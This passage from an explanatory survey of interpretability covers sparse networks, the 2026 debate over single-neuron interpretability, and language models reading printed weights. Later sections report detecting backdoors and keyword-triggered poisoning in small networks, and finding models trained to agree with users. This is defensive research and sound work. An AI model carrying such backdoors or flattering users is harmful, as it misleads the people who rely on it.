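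Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Making the weights sparser lowers ability further, and making the model larger recovers some of it. Keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights remained a problem.

Sparse weights make the letter encoder's printout tidier, but the code remains arbitrary. A hidden unit with a negative bias needs positive weights only from the four letters that turn it on, so 12 of the 24 incoming weights can be zero. None of the 24 outgoing weights can be zero, because each output has to distinguish its letter from three neighbours that each differ from it in a single hidden unit. The minimum is therefore 36 non-zero weights out of 48 for all 840 codes, so sparsity doesn't favour any one of them.

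With eight hidden units the result would be different. The network could use one unit per letter, which takes only 8 incoming and 8 outgoing weights, so a limit on non-zero weights would push it towards a local code that is easy to read. Sparsity makes units easier to name here only when there are enough of them for each letter to have its own.

### The dispute over single neurons

All of this work assumes that neurons are a poor place to look for features. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption rests on misread evidence. He had helped gather that evidence as a co-author of the 2020 work on vision models that introduced the phenomenon of superposition. His estimates treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range, called poles, separately because activity on each side can have a different meaning. In Qwen3-32B, an open language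 model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

The best-known example of a mixed neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that it detects a V shape. This is a good name because it predicts how the neuron responds to other items. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. A 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

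Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that branch out during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The link is hard to guess from the first and last items alone. But accepting such chains also makes it easier to name a neuron after the fact, because almost any two items can be connected by some path. Watching the neuron add items during training supports an explanation much better than the finished set of items does.

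The 90% should not be compared with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret, because the two figures measure different things, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%, have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the definition of "one meaning" matters far more. Cammarata notes that the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one views as a single thing.

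IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look mixed. He also worries that explaining some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron. The gating network discussed earlier is a small example, since one input's importance depended entirely on another.

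Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, put the claim to harder tests on another Qwen model. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations at each step raised the prediction error by only 2.9%, so most of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activity. They then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons:

- From a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text.
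- Replacing a neuron's strong activity with a simulation based on its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from silencing it.
- Text written to match a description could activate the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison because it seldom includes borderline cases of a neuron's meaning. The repair test is more convincing, since a description that fits for the wrong reason would be unlikely to restore the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have mixed meanings.

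Looking at outgoing weights resolves part of the disagreement. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires on seemingly unrelated inputs about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it pushes the model towards "John". An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron never mentions "John".

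They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, though it could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact. Arora and colleagues similarly found that a set of about 100 neurons could control one behaviour. Single neurons may therefore be readable even if none is sufficient to control a fact or behaviour on its own.

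Single neurons also have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Measuring a neuron's response

Researchers may be a long way from agreeing on what counts as one meaning, but they can still improve their measurements. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measures how neurons in a model for writing code respond to parts of the Python language, such as a *for* loop. The method uses three sets of prompts. Set A contains the word (here, *for*) in its proper role, set B contains the same word elsewhere, such as in a comment, and set C is ordinary code. A neuron's score is its average activity on A minus its average on B, divided by the spread of its activity on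 C. A score of 2 means that the word's role, beyond its spelling, raises the neuron's activity by twice that spread.

To find the noise, Wilam generates the prompts twice, with different surroundings, and compares the two lists of scores. The distance between them is

d = √(2(1 − cos θ))

where θ is the angle between the lists. If their cosine is 0.98, d is 0.2. Two parts of the language whose scores have a cosine of 0.5 are at a distance of 1, five times the noise, so the difference between them is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts.

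Nine checks come before any interpretation. Two of them can rule out an interpretation altogether. One shuffles the A and B labels, and the other splits a single set in half. Wilam built prompts for 188 parts of the language, and 19 of those parts failed. The baseline is the same network with random weights.

A single score can still miss structure within a neuron's range of activity. Haider et al. (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, link concepts to particular ranges and find that changing activity only within a range does less damage to other concepts than silencing the neuron. Hinton's generation unit is an early example of a unit that can't be described as simply on or off, because it has an intermediate activity for the middle generation.

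### What carries over to small networks

The methods differ in what a reader has to assume before starting:

| Method | Unit of meaning | Data needed | Assumption about the code | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights by eye | Hidden unit, or category of input | None to read, some to check | Inputs have labels; a named unit follows one property | Predict new responses; ablate |
| Sparse autoencoder | Direction in hidden space | Many hidden patterns | Few features are active at once | Change a feature; compare with an untrained network |
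| Combinatorial reading | Set of hidden units | None to read | Inputs that work together share a code | Compare with chance; check the extracted formula |
| Parameter decomposition | Part of the weights | Training inputs | Each input needs few simple parts | Remove the parts an input doesn't need |
| Weight-sparse training | Small circuit | Full training set | A few connections are enough | Remove everything outside the circuit |
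| Single-neuron reading | Neuron, or one pole of it | Usually many inputs | Each neuron has few jobs | Predict, simulate and silence the neuron |

The 90% estimate doesn't transfer to a network with three or six hidden units. Cammarata finds that a vision model with less room uses coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is possible because cars resemble one another. The encoder's letters have nothing in common that the network could use, so when each of three hidden units has to cover four letters, the split is arbitrary.

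The encoder also does not show that neurons in language models are arbitrary, because text is full of similarities that a neuron can respond to. The family tree network is closer to a language model in this respect, and some of its units can be labeled with a meaning.

For a small network trained on a structured task, the 2026 work is a reason to try reading single units first. The reader should treat the two poles of a tanh unit separately, look at what the unit adds to the outputs, and read an untrained copy of the network in the same way. Comparing the units with random mixtures of them is also worthwhile. According to *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues did this for vision models in 2013 and found the neurons no easier to interpret than the mixtures. Much of Wilam's method deals with sampling noise, which mostly disappears in a network with 32 possible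 inputs because the reader can run them all.

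## Language models that read weights printed as text

Earlier methods need a person to look at the weights or a program built to search them. In November 2026, researchers began giving the printed weights to a general-purpose language model and asking it what the network had learned to do.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, used the format of the first such study. Each line lists one unit's weights to every unit in the next layer, and the biases follow on a separate line. The eight-letter network would fill 17 lines, 12 of them for the letters and colours. The prompt also describes the inputs and outputs and asks a question such as "Which game was this network trained on?" In the simplest version, the model answers in a single reply, without running the network or any other code. A network with 13,586 weights took about 63,000 tokens at three decimal places, or 36,000 with each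 weight printed as a whole number of thousandths.

### The first study and its labelled inputs

Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab (2026) published the first results in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post that Hindustan Times dates to 2 November in *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of four networks, each of which had learned to play one game (Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man or Freeway). GPT-6 Astra had no list of candidate games and named all four correctly, in one attempt each.

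Astra had some help from the prompt, which, as Ahmed notes, labelled each group of inputs as the player's piece, moving objects, rewards, obstacles or the previous frame. Every group covered the same board of 10 × 10 squares, so each line of first-layer weights belonged to a known kind of object in a known square.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, drew those lines as a picture, colouring each square by the overall size of its weights. The squares for the player's piece formed a row in Breakout, a column in Pong and the corridors of a maze in Pac-Man. A person can recognise these shapes at a glance because the weights from squares the piece never enters keep their small starting values, like those from the unused green unit.

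When Goworek and colleagues repeated the game test three times, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both named every game every time. With scrambled weights, both did no better than chance. To find out whether the models could read more than the map, the researchers trained networks on three games of their own choosing:

- Whac-A-Mole, in which the player hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action.
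- A reversed Space Invaders, in which the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that fires at it.
- A shooting game in which the player stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots.

Astra recovered the layout in all three attempts at each game. It was clearly using the weights, because when an early Whac-A-Mole network used only six of the nine holes, Astra found exactly those six. It was much worse at working out what the actions do. It described the moles as things to collect by stepping on them, and it never identified the spaceship as the source of the bullets. It called the asteroid game Frogger all three times. In one attempt at the shooting game, it did infer that "up" and "down" must fire at something, since both actions had strong weights although the player never left its row.

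### Reading without a map

Kundu removed the map by training four networks to play Atari games from the console's memory. This consists of 128 bytes that hold values such as the position of the ball, in no visual order. All four networks had 128 inputs, 18 possible actions and 13,586 weights, so their size didn't identify the game. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each:

| Game | Correct answers | Mean confidence |
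|---|---|---|
| Pong | 5 of 5 | 0.84 |
| Freeway | 5 of 5 | 0.65 |
| Breakout | 4 of 5 | 0.56 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0 of 5 | 0.17 |

Kundu wrote the scoring rules before sending any prompts. Only the final answer counted, so a correct runner-up earned no credit. Claude passed a game if it named that game in at least three of the five attempts on its network and in no more than five of the 15 attempts on the other networks. The second condition prevents a model from passing by answering "Breakout" every time. Claude passed three of the four games.

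Claude reached its answers by looking for lines with unusually large weights and for patterns in the output layer. For Breakout, it picked out bytes 99 and 101, among others. Kundu separately calculated the size of each line (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) and found nearly the same bytes at the top, so Claude had in effect ranked the inputs by weight.

However, nothing in the weights connects byte 99 with a ball. That information comes from published lists of what each byte holds in each game, and 18 of Claude's 30 responses referred to a known memory layout. Kundu therefore counts locating the bytes as weight reading and naming them as recall. With Ms. Pac-Man, Claude found the bytes with large weights but recalled no list that fitted them, and most often answered Breakout. Identifying Freeway depended less on recall, because every action that moved the chicken up had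 a positive bias.

Recalling a method is less of a problem than recalling an answer, since a method can still give different results on new weights. In another test, Kundu gave Claude the middle layers of three small language models and let it calculate with the weights, but not run the models. Claude used an established technique, multiplying weight matrices, to look for copying heads, the components that continue a repeated piece of text. Its answer included the right head in all 15 runs. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks such abilities probably come from training on people's earlier experiments.

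In the same 15 runs, Claude always said that the training text was English. This was true of one model, but the others had learned from Python code and from Japanese in Roman letters. Claude had even estimated that the Python model used 75 to 100 different characters, compared with 26 to 38 for the others, and then explained the difference away. (Astra had named the language correctly in all six attempts by Takehi and colleagues, on similar models.)

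### When the size of a network suggests the answer

A language model can guess what a network does from its dimensions, without reading the weights. Kundu discovered this by accident with networks for four standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. To make the networks look alike, Kundu gave every network eight inputs and four actions, some of them unused or redundant. Those happen to be the dimensions of LunarLander, one of the four problems, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. It was right about the real LunarLander network all seven times, so if a study had tested only that network, Claude would have seemed to read weights perfectly. Its average confidence when wrong was about 0.82.

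In a second version with ten inputs and five actions, Claude's usual answer changed to a problem with those dimensions. It was right in all seven responses that mentioned padding or unused inputs and wrong in the other 21. In one of the correct responses, Claude noted that an unused input's weights receive no correction during training, so they should keep the exact pattern of the starting procedure. It counted six inputs without that pattern and correctly concluded that the task was Acrobot, swinging up a two-part pendulum. The leftover random weights were the best evidence available here, although such weights can mislead a person ranking inputs.

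### What the controls can rule out

Kundu also tested ten untrained networks, and Claude recognised all of them as untrained. This can be fairly easy, because a common starting procedure draws each weight between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. With 128 inputs the limit is about 0.088, so a single first-layer weight of 0.2 would be enough to show that the network no longer had those starting weights. The control shows that Claude does not name a game for every printout, but Claude could still be noticing signs of training and then guessing the game.

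Another control reordered the hidden units, which doesn't change what the network computes and so shouldn't change the answer. Claude named the Atari game in six of eight such attempts, a rate similar to its 14 of 20 on the originals. Kundu considers this test close to trivial, because each input's line keeps the same numbers in a different order, and suggests two stronger tests: reordering the input bytes and telling the model about it, or retraining from a new seed.

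*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) uses new seeds and reordered units to stop models from relying on memorised positions. On ten reading tasks, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. The models could calculate with the weights but could not run the networks. New seeds make particular weights harder to recognise, but they don't stop a model from guessing a famous task.

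In a test by Ahmed, Claude Opus 5.5 received image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, without the name of the dataset or its classes. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs in ten classes. In the usual order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 in one copy, and scrambled the values within each block of weights in another.

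| Network | Accuracy | Claude's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.36% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| Outputs reordered | 82.37% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| Weights scrambled | 7.78% | CIFAR-10, as a best guess | 45% |

Claude found the vehicle group in its new place because the weights from several hidden units have one sign for vehicles and the opposite sign for animals. It then stated that the groups matched the usual order, and it took the class names from the usual list. All nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. For example, it read automobile and truck as deer and horse.

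With scrambled weights, Claude correctly reported that the split between vehicles and animals was missing, but it didn't identify the cause. Its answer attributed the guess partly to how common CIFAR-10 is. Under Ahmed's scoring rules, any answer with less than 50% confidence passed, including this one. Scrambling removes the information any reader would need, so the test mainly shows a model's default answer.

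Claude also defaulted to CIFAR-10 for all three networks that Ahmed had trained on photographs of fast food. It described another network, which classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, as a classifier of animals. Claude labelled one of that network's hidden features, which favoured output 4, "dark green". The feature did respond to green, but its activity had almost no correlation with brightness. Claude called output 4 "frog", but the output stood for trees, and the feature was most active for trees.

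Claude correctly concluded that a network for Japanese characters had learned from greyscale images, although the prompt described colour inputs. Its calculation was sound but did not rule out colour images. It reasoned that three identical colour channels receive identical corrections, so their weights can never differ by more than the maximum possible at the start, which was 0.385. The largest difference was 0.367. A difference above 0.385 would have ruled out greyscale images, but a smaller one can also occur with colour images, as it did in two of the fast-food networks, which had learned from colour photographs.

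### Twenty attempts, four networks

Ahmed ran the reordering and scrambling tests once each, which is enough to show that a model can make this error but not how often. The nine wrong pairs shouldn't count as nine errors, because they all follow from one wrong assumption about the order of the outputs.

In Kundu's test, Claude named the correct game in 14 of 20 attempts (95% interval for the success rate: 48% to 85%), but the attempts involved only four networks. If each attempt were an independent guess among the four games, Claude would get 14 or more right about once in 34,000 experiments. If it instead made one guess per game and repeated it, it would get at least three games right about 5% of the time. Claude had no list of candidates and could have named any of 60 or more Atari games, so luck is a poor explanation either way. The result still comes from only one trained network per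 game.

Repeated attempts made more difference in a test with three pairs of language models. One model in each pair had learned to agree with the user's suggestion, and Claude identified it in six of six runs by calculating with the weights. Takehi and colleagues had reported no successes in four attempts with Astra. But Kundu also provided the vocabulary and the weights that link it to the model, which may have made the task easier. Both runs on each pair pointed to the same component, so they were hardly independent. Random guessing would identify the right model in all three pairs one time in eight.

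Kundu and Ahmed both tested only Claude Opus 5.5, so their results don't show that Astra would make the same mistakes.

### Models trained to read weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open language model, to read weights. They converted each row of weights directly into a vector inside the model instead of printing the numbers as text. The model read tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had about 2,000 weights and had learned to sort random tokens into ten classes.

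The often-quoted 99% is how often the system correctly predicted the output of a network it had not seen before, given the network's weights and an input. The language model only multiplied weights by activities, in five separate passes, and ordinary code applied the activation functions and joined the steps together. When the model had to calculate one block of two layers in a single pass, its accuracy stayed at 45%, the same as if it had ignored that block's weights. Code can already do the multiplications perfectly, so the 99% is useful as evidence that a language model can learn to use weights as input. It doesn't measure whether the model can explain them.

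A second version answered fixed questions about weights, such as whether a network had dead neurons. Kabra and colleagues trained it on about 4,400 networks, many with deliberate but harmless defects. They then tested it on backdoors, which none of the training networks had. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen output whenever a trigger appears.

The model gave a backdoored network a more suspicious score than a clean one 93% of the time for the standard kind of backdoor, and 81% of the time across a mixture of four kinds. Guessing would give 50%. In the mixed test, a simple statistic did slightly better than the model on the standard kind (93% against 89%), but it scored 52% and 45% on two other kinds, where the model scored 74% and 77%.

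At the setting that caught 94% of standard backdoors, the model also flagged 20% of clean networks, which would be a serious problem in practice. If ten networks in every 1,000 had a backdoor, it would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag 198 clean ones. The model was weakest when the trigger came last in the input, because that backdoor largely bypasses the attention weights. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the model detects statistical traces of backdoors, not the mechanism, and they have not tested it on networks of realistic size.

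Learning to simulate networks didn't help overall either. Starting the second version from parts of the trained simulator reduced its score on the mixed test from 81% to 73%.

General models have a similar limitation when they audit networks. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra which of two small language models they had poisoned to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra never found the keyword, but it chose the right model in all ten runs when the poison was present throughout training. Its evidence was that the weights for a few rare tokens had been trained in the poisoned model but were still at their starting values in the clean one. When the poison was added after training, Astra chose correctly in seven of ten runs, and guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time.

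### Inputs, units and names

Language models are better at finding which inputs a network relies on than at saying what the inputs or units stand for. But a language model that picks out lines with large weights will make the same mistakes as any other method that ranks inputs by weight, including those caused by gates, cancellation and correlated inputs. Kundu compared Claude's chosen bytes with the sizes of their weights, which confirms that Claude read the weights correctly but not that the network relies on those bytes. Scrambling byte 99 during play and measuring any drop in score would test whether the network relies on that byte.

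There is less evidence about hidden units, because most of these studies concern the whole network. In the satellite network, Claude correctly said that one feature responds to green. It described another as blue, but that feature's activity tended to fall as the images became bluer.

The clearest success with hidden units involves a Breakout network whose weights were written directly by Astra, not trained. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero. When Goworek and colleagues gave the weights and the rules of the game to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each translated the network into a Python program without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Both models also assigned the six active first-layer units the roles described in Astra's design notes. Two track the ball's direction, and four predict where it will land.

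Those units can be named because Astra assigned each one a function before setting its weights. Training doesn't do this, so the result is little evidence about trained networks. The eight-letter encoder would be a good test of units without assigned functions. To answer "What does hidden unit 2 stand for?" correctly, a model would have to list the letters that turn the unit on and add that another seed would probably give a different list. A model that answers "curved letters" might describe the split correctly, but it would be choosing a name for the unit after training.

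### A protocol for judging a claim

To test whether a language model can read weights, a researcher can take the following steps:

1. Train new networks from several seeds, and give networks for different tasks the same dimensions.
2. Before sending the first prompt, write down what counts as a correct answer and how often the model may give that answer for other networks.
3. Ask separately which inputs matter, which units or outputs belong together, and what they stand for. Score the three answers separately.
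4. Reorder the inputs and outputs and check that the answers follow them. Include untrained and scrambled networks, for which the model should say that the weights don't identify a task.
5. Make a heatmap or a simple ranking from the same weights, and see whether the language model finds anything more.
6. Turn the model's description into predictions, such as how far accuracy will fall when one category is shuffled, and run the network to check them.
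7. Report how many different networks the model read correctly, as well as how many attempts succeeded.
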